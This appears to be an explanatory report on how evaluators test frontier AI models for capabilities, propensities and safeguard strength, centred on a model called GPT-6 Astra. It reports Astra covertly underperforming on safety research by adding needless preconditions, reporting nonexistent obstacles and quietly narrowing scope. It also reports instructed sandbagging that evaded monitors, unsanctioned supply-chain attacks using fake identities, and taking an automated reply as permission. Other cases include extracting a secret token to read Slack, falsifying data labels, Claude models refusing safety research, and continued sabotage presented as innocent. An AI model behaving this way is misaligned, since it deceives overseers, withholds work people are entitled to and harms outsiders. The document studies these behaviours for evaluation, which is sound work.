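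SecureBio's longer practical tasks are easier to interpret because it used the helpful-only checkpoint for several of them. One task was to reproduce biological AI models from published papers without help. Helpful-only Astra reached 83% of the published performance, compared with 69% for GPT-5.6 Sol on the same six papers. On a test of evading DNA order screening, the helpful-only versions of both models scored almost the same, at 0.728 and 0.726. Astra produced the first response to earn full marks on both of the test's criteria, but SecureBio's expert reviewers were unsure whether it would work in practice.

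### The evidence for rating Astra Critical in cybersecurity

Astra's successes were enough to rate it Critical, so a helpful-only model was not necessary. OpenAI considers the Critical threshold met if a model can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human intervention. A model also meets the threshold if, given only a broad goal, it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets from start to finish.

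| Evidence | Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | Configuration stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | 100% | 78.5% | Daybreak Blue |
| ExploitBench with recent flaws | Used two unknown flaws | Far fewer successes | Daybreak Blue |
| ExploitGym | 42.4% | 30.3% | "Without protective restrictions", in a press report |
| SRE-Bench, best of four attempts | 99.2% | 68.7% | None in the text |
| Sandbox Bench | 10 of 22 | 1 of 22 | None in the text |
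| Attacks on a browser and an operating system | Working exploits for both | Not given | Standard coding tools; protections not described |
| Irregular's FrontierCyber | 86 of 226 | 34 of 226 | No internet access; protections not described |

ExploitBench tests models on 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. For each one, the model receives the source code, a short description and the patch that fixed the flaw, and tries to build an exploit. It gets partial credit for intermediate steps and full credit for running code of its choice. Astra scored 100% even at the lowest reasoning effort tested.

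OpenAI warns that the score may be inflated, because these flaws could have been in Astra's training data. In one case, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given and instead used a different published one that it recalled. OpenAI therefore built a second set from 20 serious V8 flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended. Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol. It also found and used two unreported flaws, which it could hardly have memorised.

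The attacks on real software are the most relevant evidence for the threshold. OpenAI's experts gave Astra a goal, the source code and ordinary research tools, then supervised without offering ideas. Astra could share the task among up to 64 subagents, or copies working in parallel. After 29 hours, it had a working exploit for a browser, but the experts found that the build it had attacked lacked some of the protections in the public version. Astra adapted the exploit to the official release in another 12 hours. On a hardened operating system, it turned an ordinary user's access into full control within 12 hours.

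Irregular, a security company, got less dramatic results when it tested Astra independently. It saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven challenges in the hardest category. But Astra did find previously unknown flaws in browsers, phones and cloud databases, including one that would let an outsider read and change any data in a widely used database system. It also succeeded at least once on nine of ten scenarios that require a long series of attack steps, compared with six for GPT-5.6 Sol.

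The two sets of findings may be compatible, because the targets were different and OpenAI's experts gave Astra many hours and many parallel agents. If Irregular worked with a smaller budget, or if refusals stopped some attempts, its negative results would understate what Astra can do. However, the published evidence of success against hardened systems covers only one browser and one operating system, while the first condition refers to "many" such systems. The Critical rating is a judgement that these successes would generalise. That judgement is reasonable, particularly since being wrong would mean stricter safeguards than necessary.

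It is less clear which configurations produced the benchmark scores. OpenAI attributes the ExploitBench score to Daybreak Blue access, which still blocks some requests, but Finance.ua's *OpenAI представила GPT-6 Astra*, a report on a Ukrainian financial news site, describes the same score as a result without protective restrictions. The discrepancy hardly matters for ExploitBench, because Astra scored 100%, but it could matter for ExploitGym, a set of 869 harder challenges. If a classifier or a refusal interrupted some of Astra's attempts there, its score of 42.4% is too low. None of these scores is explicitly attributed to a helpful-only model, so they establish that Astra is over the threshold but don't reliably show how far over.

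The same OpenAI system card includes UK AISI's finding that Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations. This finding is about how Astra tends to behave and adds little evidence about the limits of its skill.

OpenAI's third rating, that Astra was below the High threshold for AI self-improvement, requires an upper limit on the model's capability. The rating rests partly on a test of finding bugs in OpenAI's own research experiments, where Astra scored 78%, under the indicative threshold. Few of these tasks look like ones a model would refuse. But the rating assumes that Astra performed as well as it could, and OpenAI has since found that it did not on some research work.

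### Weak elicitation and password-locked models

Charnock and colleagues use the term false negative for a dangerous ability that a model has but evaluators do not detect, and argue that wider access reduces this risk. Removing refusals deals with only one cause of false negatives. A helpful-only model may still perform worse than it could because it lacks a tool it needs, runs out of time or misunderstands the task. A determined attacker could spend months fixing such problems.

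Sandbagging is harder to deal with because the model underperforms deliberately, so more time or better tools may not help. In 2024, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues studied a controlled version of the problem in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*. They trained models to show certain abilities only when the prompt contained a password, and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. They then tried to recover the hidden abilities without the password. Because they knew what each model could do, they could measure how much they had recovered.

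Fine-tuning on a few high-quality demonstrations was often enough to restore the full ability. Training on one locked skill could unlock others, even ones behind a different password. Reinforcement learning also often worked when the researchers had no demonstrations and could only score the model's answers.

This result offers only limited reassurance, for three reasons. First, someone has to provide the demonstrations, and nobody can do so for a skill that exceeds human ability, which is where a hidden capability would matter most. Second, the method requires training access, so an institute that can only send prompts to a helpful-only model cannot use it. Third, the researchers had installed the sandbagging themselves, in a simple form, and a model that developed the behaviour during ordinary training might be harder or easier to unlock.

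### Underperformance on instruction

OpenAI tested whether automated monitors could detect Astra underperforming on purpose. The researchers told it to do badly on WMDP, a multiple-choice test of knowledge relevant to weapons, and on Monorepo-Bench, a set of internal programming tasks.

On WMDP, Astra's accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. The same instruction had the same effect on GPT-5.6 Sol. A 16-point drop would be enough to move many models below a threshold, and the lower score would not look odd to an outsider, who has no honest score to compare it with.

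The difference between the models appeared when the researchers also asked them to avoid detection. A monitor that checked GPT-5.6 Sol's chain of thought specifically for sandbagging caught nearly all of the questions the model got wrong on purpose. With Astra, the same kind of monitor caught fewer than 11% on WMDP and none on the programming tasks. OpenAI also tried the first layer of its production monitoring, which covers the model's actions as well as its reasoning. On WMDP, it caught almost no sandbagging by either model, even when they weren't told to hide it. OpenAI concluded that if a model tried to sandbag covertly, the company "would likely be unable to catch it reliably".

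These experiments measure an ability, as a test of exploit writing does. Astra underperformed because someone told it to. When the researchers merely mentioned that its reasoning was being monitored, it did not hide its sandbagging on WMDP any better than before. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) makes the same distinction and adds that Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to break safety restrictions overall. Still, the result weakens one check available to outside testers. Charnock and colleagues recommend access to the chain of thought partly because it can help distinguish a refusal or apparent underperformance from a real lack of ability.

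UK AISI's measurements suggest why this check is less useful with Astra. When the institute asked the models to obey a constraint on how they wrote their reasoning, Astra complied in 93% of cases and GPT-5.6 Sol in 48%. Astra could also solve much harder mathematics problems without writing down any reasoning, which would leave testers less to read. AISI estimates that it could solve half of the problems that would take a person about 31 minutes this way, compared with under 4 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol, although Astra may have seen some of the problems in training.

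Complicated hidden work still seems to leave traces. In another experiment, OpenAI asked Astra to solve difficult mathematics problems in secret while doing ordinary programming, and a monitor that could see everything always caught it. Getting a question wrong on purpose is simpler, so it may not leave such traces.

### Underperformance without instruction

By Astra's release in September, at least one OpenAI researcher suspected that the model was sandbagging unprompted. The newsletter Transformer quoted Marcus Williams, who works on monitoring at OpenAI, as "very worried" that Astra was doing so on safety-related tasks it disliked. On 4 November 2026, OpenAI published a report on what it called covert underperformance.

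According to *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*, an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, OpenAI first noticed the problem on 20 August. Researchers complained that Astra added unnecessary preconditions to safety work, abandoned working solutions and reported obstacles that did not exist. One project, on evaluating sabotage by models, made no progress for days until the researcher switched models.

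OpenAI made pairs of programming tasks with the same technical content. It changed only the names, comments and documentation, so that one task in each pair looked like AI safety research and the other like AI capabilities research. It then scored each model's work against a hidden list of requirements. Astra met about 16% of the requirements on the capabilities versions and about 10% on the safety versions. GPT-5.6 Sol scored essentially the same on both.

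Open refusals explain little of this 6-point gap, which was still 5 points when OpenAI excluded them. Excluding the cases in which Astra's reasoning contained an explicit decision to withhold help reduced the gap only to 4.7 points. The gap fell to 0.75 points when OpenAI also excluded every case in which the reasoning contained even a brief ethical doubt.

The 5-point figure is the most troubling for capability testing. The corrections described above, whether they drop refusals or count them as successes, depend on the tester recognising refusals. Here, most of the lost performance came from transcripts in which the model appeared to be attempting the task. A tester who applied the standard correction would have recovered about a sixth of the gap and had no reason to look for the rest.

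The behaviour also occurred in normal use. When OpenAI's employees used Astra for safety and alignment work, its reasoning showed a decision to withhold help without telling the user in 0.25% of requests, compared with 0.11% for capabilities work. In the newsletter post *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, which quotes the report at length, thezvi notes that these figures may be a lower bound, because the paired tests found lost performance even where Astra stated no decision to withhold help. Kovacs (2026), in *OpenAI Finds GPT-6 Astra Quietly Holding Back on Internal Red-Teaming, Exploit Tasks*, reported that the company's monitors mostly missed the behaviour.

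Individual cases resemble requests a capability tester might make. Astra narrowed the scope of an analysis of software exploits and filtered out some of the samples in a safety evaluation, both times without clearly telling the user why. If this happened during an institute's test, the report would show a lower score and perhaps fewer completed tasks, with nothing to suggest that the model could have done more.

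OpenAI found no evidence that Astra was strategically hiding its abilities to influence decisions about its release or obstruct safety research. OpenAI's simplest hypothesis is that the model was too cautious, which is consistent with the gap growing by 50% when the model was told to be careful. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, thought safety research resembles the requests models learn to refuse, but not clearly enough to trigger a refusal. An OpenAI employee who writes as roon said Astra seemed uncomfortable with tasks such as training other models to perform jailbreaks.

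Others were less reassured. Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher, replied that an aligned model would simply tell the user it did not want to help. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute took the surprise as a sign that OpenAI did not understand what was happening inside its model. OpenAI concedes that it cannot rule out motives that Astra never wrote down. Caution is the better explanation on the published evidence, mainly because the gap follows expressions of ethical doubt so closely. However, the reason the model held back makes little difference to someone reading a test score.

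The cause affects whether a helpful-only model would have the same problem. If the behaviour is a side effect of training a model to avoid harm, a version without that training might not show it, which would be another reason to use one. But if the developer made its helpful-only model by training away open refusals, the behaviour could remain, because that training would not necessarily penalise it. Running the paired tasks on a helpful-only Astra would help settle the question.

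OpenAI tried to trace the cause of the gap, which was close to zero at the start of Astra's reinforcement learning and grew to 6 points by the end. In certain tests, one of the automated graders used in that training marked covert underperformance relatively favourably compared with open refusal or completing the work in full. OpenAI also found that when it subtracted the weight changes associated with a fine-tuning data set from the finished model, performance on safety tasks improved and the gap vanished. IT之家 reports that neither finding established the cause. Still, the experiment with the weights suggests that a developer can sometimes recover the missing performance by editing a model, even without knowing exactly what went wrong.

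The episode is also relevant to Astra's self-improvement rating. The debugging test on which the model scored 78% includes six tasks about auditing the alignment of AI systems, a kind of work where it tended to hold back. No public estimate exists of how much this affected the score, though six tasks could not have changed it by much more than a tenth. But the rating depended on the model being below a threshold, so even a small loss of effort could have affected it.

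Testers can look for this kind of underperformance with OpenAI's design, giving the model the same technical problem once with a worrying description and once with a neutral one. They can treat any gap as a warning that the lower score is not the model's limit. The comparison would not expose a model that held back equally on both versions. It also becomes less informative if the model can tell that it is being tested, and this is becoming more likely. Summarising the system card for Astra's successor, thezvi notes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that the newer model showed more signs of recognising evaluations and was better in some tests at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

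## Testing the production model with classifiers switched off

A helpful-only model can show what a model is able to do, but its weights differ from those the public will use. To learn how the released model behaves on its own, testers need the production model with its classifiers off. This version has the same refusal training as the released model, and because no classifier intervenes, its behavior in a test comes from the model and its instructions.

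The production model with its classifiers switched off is suitable for propensity tests. If an unauthorised attack takes six steps and a classifier blocks the model at the second, the tester learns that the classifier worked once, but not whether the model would have continued to the sixth. With the classifier off, the tester can see how far the model goes and how it justifies its actions.

OpenAI runs many of its own behavioural tests with classifiers switched off. One checks whether the model respects a barrier it meets during office work, such as an access-denied error. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol looked for a way around the barrier in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. OpenAI leaves out its outer safeguards when measuring the model because, it notes, they would plausibly stop many of these attempts.

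Switching off the classifiers leaves the system prompt in place, and its wording can strongly affect the model's behaviour. OpenAI tested its models on workplace tasks in which they could make mistakes, such as making an unapproved purchase. It ran the tasks with and without a written policy on when to ask the user for confirmation. The policy cut GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of bad outcomes from 18.8% to 8.0%, but Astra's only from 3.4% to 3.0%. A tester who leaves out the developer's usual instructions may therefore record behaviour that most users would rarely see.

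Testers also use this configuration to measure capability. OpenAI says that UK AISI disabled GPT-5.6 Sol's cyber classifiers in a July 2026 evaluation "to measure underlying capability". The model could still refuse, so a low score could reflect either refusal or inability. The same problem affects AISI's Zero Energy test, in which models try to take over a simulated company network with no deliberately planted route in. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reported that Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in every run they completed, and that GPT-5.6 Sol always failed.

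AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, but that wording doesn't specify whether the models still had refusal training. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* is no more specific. It describes models without the guardrails against cyberattacks found in the public versions. The successes are evidence of capability either way. GPT-5.6 Sol's failures probably reflect a lack of skill, but if the model could still refuse, some of them might have been refusals.

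None of these tests shows whether the classifiers work, because the classifiers take no part in them.

### AISI's simulated supply-chain attacks

A supply-chain attack reaches its victims through software they trust, for example by inserting malicious code into an open-source library that many programs use. By the summer of 2026, several AI systems had taken unsanctioned actions during cybersecurity tests. These included supply-chain attacks on real targets, one of them during AISI's own testing on the live internet. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes a pre-release experiment testing whether Astra would do the same.

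AISI asked the model only to complete a cybersecurity evaluation. *New AISI Report Details How GPT-6 Astra Turned CTF Challenges* (Gooding, 2026) describes it as a capture-the-flag challenge, in which the attacker has to retrieve a hidden piece of text. AISI made the situation tempting. According to OpenAI, earlier attempts at the challenge had failed, and internet access appeared to be on by accident.

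AISI simulated the internet access and everything Astra could reach through it using Petri, a tool in which other language models write the response to each command the tested model gives. The simulation included an open-source project where Astra could submit code and argue with the maintainers. AISI turned off the cyber classifiers, which are designed to block unsanctioned activity, because it wanted to measure what the model would attempt "with no interventions".

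*GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations* (Constantin, 2026) describes a typical run, in which Astra chose a software project outside the exercise, wrote malicious code for it and created fake identities to submit the code for human review. Sometimes it sent harmless contributions first to build trust, or posted supportive comments from other fake accounts. In some runs, it argued against security reviews that had identified the danger.

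Constantin reports that Astra completed an attack in 29.2% of runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%. GPT-5.5 never did, although AISI gave it a smaller set of tests.

In a group of runs chosen because they were likely to produce out-of-scope behaviour, Astra considered the scope of its task in its chain of thought every time. OpenAI also reports that Astra tried to ask the user for permission in 81% of cases. The only reply it could get was an automated message telling it to use its best judgement, and in 27% of cases it went ahead anyway. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* adds that Astra sometimes treated the message as approval even when its own reasoning noted that the reply was probably automated. Astra was right to ask, which the two older models never did, but wrong to accept this reply as permission.

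AISI then made the instructions clearer, telling Astra that only the listed, local parts of the environment were in scope. On the ten scenarios most likely to trigger the behaviour, complete attacks fell from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49, or about one in twelve. If AISI picked those scenarios because of their high rates in the same runs, some of the fall would be due to chance. But even at the average rate of 29.2%, Astra would have completed about 14 attacks in 49 runs, so the new wording almost certainly helped.

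### Two sets of figures for one evaluation

OpenAI published results from AISI's evaluation in Astra's system card on 3 September, more than three weeks before AISI published its own account. The system card's numbers are noticeably lower than AISI's.

| Account | Instructions and scenarios | Astra's attacks |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Scope does not mention the internet | 60 of 499 runs (12.0%) |
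| OpenAI | Scope more explicitly rules out the internet | 2 of 500 runs (0.4%) |
| Constantin, on AISI's report | Overall result | 29.2% of runs |
| Constantin, on AISI's report | Ten most affected scenarios, original wording | 26 of 50 runs (52%) |
| Constantin, on AISI's report | Ten most affected scenarios, clearer scope | 4 of 49 runs (8.2%) |

The ten-scenario figures are high because they come from the worst scenarios. The remaining gap, between 12.0% and 29.2%, is too large to be chance, because the sampling error for 499 independent runs would be about plus or minus three percentage points. A stricter definition of an attack doesn't seem to explain it either. The 29.2% counts only complete attacks, while OpenAI refers to a range of malicious actions that includes supply-chain attacks, and a broader count should give a higher rate.

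The figures most likely differ because they come from different rounds of testing. OpenAI wrote in the system card that AISI was still running follow-up experiments, so AISI may have changed the scenarios or tested a different checkpoint before it published. This is an inference from the dates and descriptions, but it explains the size of the gap better than the alternatives.

One of the two attempts at clearer instructions dealt with internet access directly, while the other told Astra that anything not on a list was out of scope. The explicit rule about the internet leaves less room for interpretation, which may be why so few attacks remained in that version.

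The rate varies so much with the scenarios and their wording that neither 12.0% nor 29.2% is a good estimate of how often Astra would do this in general use. The comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol is more informative, if both models faced the same scenarios.

### Whether Astra recognised the simulation

AISI considers simulation awareness the main limitation of its results. Astra often raised the possibility that its surroundings were simulated, and sometimes correctly pointed out mistakes in them. If it attacked only when it had worked out that the targets were fake, the tests would be what OpenAI calls "notably weaker evidence" about what it would do in the real world.

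However, a model can say its targets are simulated when they are real. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes AISI tests that recreated the July incident, in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had attempted a supply-chain attack against real people. In the recreations, Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were part of the evaluation. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other developers.

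They recommend that evaluators treat such behaviour as important evidence of an alignment failure even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. This seems right, because the model may be using "it's only a simulation" as an excuse for an attack it would have made anyway. But the 29.2% is still not a forecast, and AISI does not use it as one. Help Net Security quotes the institute's conclusion that it is "possible the model could attempt this unsanctioned behaviour" outside a simulation.

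### OpenAI's honeypot test

OpenAI had run its own test of whether Astra would attack something outside its assigned task, and it never did.

The test was prompted by an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI agents working on ExploitGym, the set of exploit-writing challenges described earlier, broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI took some of the hardest ExploitGym problems and planted a second flag in the surrounding infrastructure as bait (a honeypot). One of the planted services was an internal Python package registry with a security flaw. By exploiting it, an agent could turn an ordinary account into an administrator's, read confidential evaluation files and steal the flag. This took about as much work as one of the easier ExploitGym problems, so a model was unlikely to do it by accident.

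The models had no instruction to leave the registry alone. OpenAI wanted to know whether they would recognise that attacking it was wrong, no matter how often their legitimate attempts had failed.

At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on the bait in 55.4% of runs. Astra never attacked it, and it solved the assigned problem legitimately in 1.3% of runs. *Path to Astra*, which OpenAI published two days before the system card, gives GPT-5.6 Sol's figure as 56%. Since 55.4% would round to 55%, the two figures probably come from slightly different sets of runs, but the difference is too small to affect the comparison. OpenAI also describes the protections in two ways, as safeguards in observation-only mode and as an absence of cyber safeguards. For a propensity test, the two are equivalent as long as nothing interrupts the model.

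OpenAI penalised cheating and unauthorised actions in other training tasks, but says it did not build training environments to target this test or to reproduce the Hugging Face incident. Astra's result is therefore some evidence that the training generalised to an unfamiliar case. OpenAI warns against concluding more than that, because the test covers only two planted services in unusually difficult challenges.

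A model might also decline to attack because it recognizes the honeypot. OpenAI checked the models' chains of thought for reasoning about how they would be graded or monitored, and found much more of it in this test than in simulated everyday coding work. Astra's reasoning of this kind was mostly about whether the task was deliberately impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol also speculated about the honeypot, yet it attacked in more than half of the runs. Suspecting a honeypot therefore doesn't appear to explain why Astra behaved better, though Astra can do a good deal of reasoning without writing it down.

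Apollo Research had three days to test a near-final version of Astra. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But at maximum reasoning effort, about half of Astra's samples contained remarks about being evaluated. According to OpenAI, Apollo concluded that, given this awareness and the short testing time, the low rates were not substantial evidence for or against Astra being aligned.

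### How both results can be true

GPT-5.6 Sol did far worse than Astra in OpenAI's test but better in AISI's. Both results could be correct, because "staying in scope" covers more than one tendency, and a test may measure some of them better than others.

The honeypot test and AISI's scenarios tempted the model in different ways. In the honeypot test, the forbidden target was part of the test infrastructure, and attacking it was a way of cheating, which OpenAI's training penalised. AISI's scenarios involved a long campaign of deception against outsiders, on an internet connection that Astra might have thought it was allowed to use. A model could learn to leave its test infrastructure alone without learning that strangers' software is also off limits. AISI's scenarios also included automated replies that Astra sometimes took as permission, and OpenAI describes nothing comparable in its test.

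Skill may explain some of the reversal. AISI's main figure counts completed attacks, and completing one takes many steps, so a more capable model could score higher even if it were no more likely to start one. Skill can't explain all of it, since AISI found that Astra engaged in unsanctioned attack activity more often in general.

The simulation could also have widened the gap. If Astra detected that AISI's internet was fake, it may have done things it would otherwise avoid. The honeypot could have the opposite effect, with a model behaving well because it detects signs of being watched.

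The results of OpenAI's broadest behavioural test fall between these extremes. The company took 54,218 real coding tasks from its own staff and had each model produce the next turn, with another model simulating the tools. Astra was flagged 34 times for serious misbehaviour, and GPT-5.6 Sol was flagged 73 times. In one flagged case, a user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications. Astra extracted a secret token from a running service and used it to read Slack messages, although nothing in the conversation had clearly allowed this. Astra was flagged more often than GPT-5.6 Sol for searching for credentials, but less often for most other kinds of misbehaviour.

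Before the release, OpenAI wrote that Astra was "far more likely" than GPT-5.6 Sol to respect explicit restrictions and remain within its authorised scope. The evidence on explicit restrictions is strong, and AISI's results with clearer instructions partly support it. The claim about scope is too general, because AISI's results suggest that Astra may be the more dangerous of the two when a task is hard, the limits are vague and there seems to be a way out.

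### What refusals hide in behavioural tests

A model that refuses to start a task cannot misbehave during it, so refusals make a model look less dangerous in a propensity test, just as they make it look less capable in a capability test.

AISI encountered this when it tested whether models would sabotage AI safety research. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) put GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 4.1 and a pre-release snapshot of Claude Opus 4.5 in the role of a research assistant inside an AI company. Each task involved changing, improving or monitoring an AI model's behaviour, and gave the assistant opportunities to do the work badly on purpose. The researchers varied the goal and method of the research, whether the model under study was the assistant itself, and whether the assistant worked alone or with a user.

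The testers found no clear case of sabotage. An automated grader flagged a few runs, but human reviewers checked a sample of these and judged every run in the sample a false alarm. However, the Opus 4.5 snapshot and Sonnet 4.5 often refused the work, while GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 refused much less.

The refusals depended mainly on the purpose of the research. The two models objected to making other models less inclined to preserve themselves or report wrongdoing, and sometimes argued that such behaviour was worth keeping. They also said that an AI system should not help train itself, or should not change production models without human approval. Yet removing the threat that the research would alter or replace the assistant did not change their overall refusal rate.

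Refusals weaken a finding of no sabotage. If a model completes 100 independent runs without sabotage, its true sabotage rate could still be as high as about 3%, at 95% confidence. If it refuses 40 of them, only 60 runs test for sabotage, and the limit rises to about 5%. More importantly, the refused runs involve the research the model objects to most, and so would have the strongest motive to sabotage. The other 60 runs provide little information about those cases.

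Cases that go untested because a model refuses can still arise after release, since users don't always accept a refusal. When Sonnet 4.5 declined to help an AISI researcher with a real project, the researcher wrote a file explaining why the work mattered, and the model then complied. In the autonomous tests, both refusing models sometimes declared a task finished without attempting it, then did the work after two or three automated reminders. How a model behaves after reluctantly complying therefore matters in practice.

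Petri partly remedies this by letting the evaluator return to an earlier point in the conversation and try another approach when a model refuses. This produces several branches for each run, and the result depends on which ones the researchers count. Souly and colleagues therefore measured outcomes separately for the last branch, for any branch and as an average over all branches. Counting only the last branch would hide refusals in earlier ones.

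Later models refused less often. AISI's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* reports near-zero refusals from Claude Opus 4.7 and a pre-release snapshot of Claude Mythos Preview, and again finds no spontaneous sabotage. The suite had grown to 297 scenarios. Because these two models attempted nearly all the work, the result covers many cases that refusals would previously have hidden.

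AISI also added a test that starts partway through an act of sabotage. The model receives a history of reasoning and actions that already shows an intention to sabotage the research, and can correct the problem or carry on. Mythos Preview actively continued the sabotage 7% of the time, Opus 4.6 did so 3% of the time, and Opus 4.7 never did. When Mythos Preview continued after a history that included reasoning about sabotage, it presented its work as innocent in 65% of cases. AISI treats these results as less direct evidence because a model may never encounter such a history in normal use. All the models could reliably distinguish the sabotage scenarios from real deployment data when asked to.

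A model that rarely refuses may still not be doing its best. Before Astra's release, AISI ran its sabotage tests on the model, found no sabotage and saw very few refusals. Two months later, OpenAI reported the covert underperformance on safety research described earlier. AISI had looked for recognisable sabotage in individual transcripts, while OpenAI detected the underperformance by comparing scores on matched pairs of tasks. A model that holds back without refusing could therefore pass AISI's kind of test but be caught by OpenAI's.

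### Why a helpful-only model is the wrong subject

Testers could avoid the refusals by running these scenarios on a helpful-only model, but they would then be studying the behaviour of a model that few people will use.

The extra training that separates the production model from the helpful-only version can affect sabotage and unauthorised attacks as well as refusals. Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 refused some research because they objected to its purpose. A helpful-only version might not have those objections, and would then have no reason to sabotage the work. If it sabotaged nothing in testing, that would be poor evidence that a production model with those objections would behave the same way.

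In AISI's supply-chain scenarios, the error could be in the opposite direction. A helpful-only Astra might attack more often than the public version because it lacked training that restrains the public version. The difference would depend on which parts of the safety training OpenAI had left out, and a tester might not know which parts those were.

Testers can take the higher of the helpful-only and production models' scores when they measure capability, but not when they measure propensities. A helpful-only model may behave worse than the production model in one scenario and better in another, so its results don't even give a worst case for the model the developer will release.

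## Testing whether the safeguards hold on the full system

Testers have to attack the full production system to learn whether someone could misuse the product that customers buy, because a test with the classifiers off cannot show this. They act as attackers with something specific to obtain, limited time and freedom to try whatever might work.

### UK AISI's five steps

In February 2025, UK AISI published a procedure for evaluating safeguards, *Principles for safeguard evaluation*. UK AISI wrote it for developers, but outside testers depend on the same steps.

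The developer starts by stating what its safeguards must prevent. AISI suggests deriving this from the usage policy, so that a rule against using the model for cyberattacks becomes a requirement that the safeguards stop people from doing so. The requirement should also name the attackers the safeguards are meant to stop. Otherwise, nobody can tell whether a successful attack counts as a failure, since a safeguard meant only to stop a lone amateur may not stop a team of professionals.

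Next, the developer lists the safeguards it plans to use. System safeguards, such as refusals and classifiers, prevent people with access to the model from getting harmful help. Access safeguards keep dangerous people from using the model. Maintenance safeguards are meant to keep the other two effective as new attacks appear. AISI's procedure excludes protection against the theft of model weights.

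The developer then gathers evidence, for example by having people attack the system, running a fixed set of harmful prompts, or using other AI systems to search for weaknesses. AISI recommends that third parties collect some of the evidence or check the developer's evidence. The developer also plans how it will repeat the assessment after release. Finally, it writes an argument that the safeguards meet the requirement and will continue to meet it, and outside reviewers can criticise this argument.

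These steps don't include a pass mark. If experts need 20 hours to get past the safeguards, someone still has to decide whether 20 hours is enough. AISI took up this problem in May 2025 in *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, a summary of a longer paper it wrote with Redwood Research and others.

### From hours of attack to an estimate of risk

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical developer whose model would be dangerous without its safeguards. The developer is concerned about novice attackers, who have little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend.

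Experts on the threat write a set of harmful requests that represent the route to harm. A red team then tries to get the safeguarded model to fulfil them, in any order and with any input. For each tester, the developer plots the number of requests fulfilled against the time spent getting round the safeguards. The testers should on average be more competent than the novices they stand in for, and should have competitive resources and a good incentive to succeed.

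Account bans would make these measurements erratic, because a tester who keeps losing accounts spends less time attacking. The developer therefore lets its testers keep their accounts, tells them when they would have lost one, and adds a penalty to their time. To set the penalty, a separate team tries to get past the identity checks meant to stop banned users from returning. Some ways of getting past the checks are illegal, so the developer may have to rely on expert judgement for those.

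The developer then estimates how many people would attempt the harm, how long each would persist, and how likely each would be to succeed after a given amount of work. Evading safeguards leaves them less time for the attack itself. As an example with invented numbers, suppose 100 novices make an attempt each year, of whom 80 give up after one month and 20 after six. The table gives each person's chance of success.

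| Situation | Those who give up after one month | Those who give up after six months | Expected successes per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI model | 0% | 0.1% | 0.02 |
| Helpful-only model | 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.18 |
| Safeguarded model that takes two months to jailbreak | 0% | 0.3% | 0.06 |

The helpful-only model adds 0.16 expected successes per year, and the safeguarded one adds 0.04. The safeguards therefore remove three-quarters of the added risk, even though everyone who persists for six months gets past them. To judge whether the safeguards are adequate, the developer has to compare the remaining risk with the limit it has set, because finding a jailbreak is not enough to show that they are inadequate.

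A published, working jailbreak might cut the two months to a few minutes, and would bring the risk back almost to the level of the helpful-only model. Clymer and colleagues therefore have the developer forecast the risk over the time it needs to respond, which they set at one month for illustration. Even if the safeguards suddenly stopped working, the risk would have to stay below the limit until the developer had repaired them or restricted access.

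The main weakness of this method is its inputs. Red-teamers can measure the hours, but estimates of the number of would-be attackers and their patience come largely from expert surveys. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) similarly notes that red-teaming can measure how difficult it is to reach a dangerous capability, but that relating this difficulty to overall risk needs more research. The method is probably more reliable for comparing two sets of safeguards, or for noticing that the risk is rising, than for deciding whether the absolute risk is acceptable.

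### Why safeguard testers also want a helpful-only model

When a jailbreak works, the tester still needs to know how much the model's answer would help an attacker. Clymer and colleagues grade each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the helpful-only model's answer).

Suppose a jailbroken model gives confident instructions that leave out an essential step. If the helpful-only model includes the step, the attack extracted only part of what the model could provide. If the helpful-only model omits it too, the model may not know the step, and the attack has extracted all it could. The jailbroken answer would then score 1, even though it might be useless in practice. The score measures how completely the safeguards failed, so testers also need experts or a capability test to judge the danger.

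Testers can also use different configurations to find out which layer failed. They can turn the classifiers off to see whether the model itself refuses, or put a helpful-only model behind working classifiers so that every block must come from the classifiers. Someone who attacks only the public product may get nothing but an error message, and could spend days changing a part of the attack that was already working.

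Separate tests of each layer cannot replace an attack on the whole system, because the layers' individual failure rates don't show how many prompts would get past both. Astra's refusal training let through 8.5% of OpenAI's cyber jailbreak prompts. Suppose its classifiers would miss 5% of the same prompts. If the two layers failed independently, about 0.4% of the prompts would get past both. But if every prompt that got past the classifiers also got past the refusal training, the figure would be 5%.

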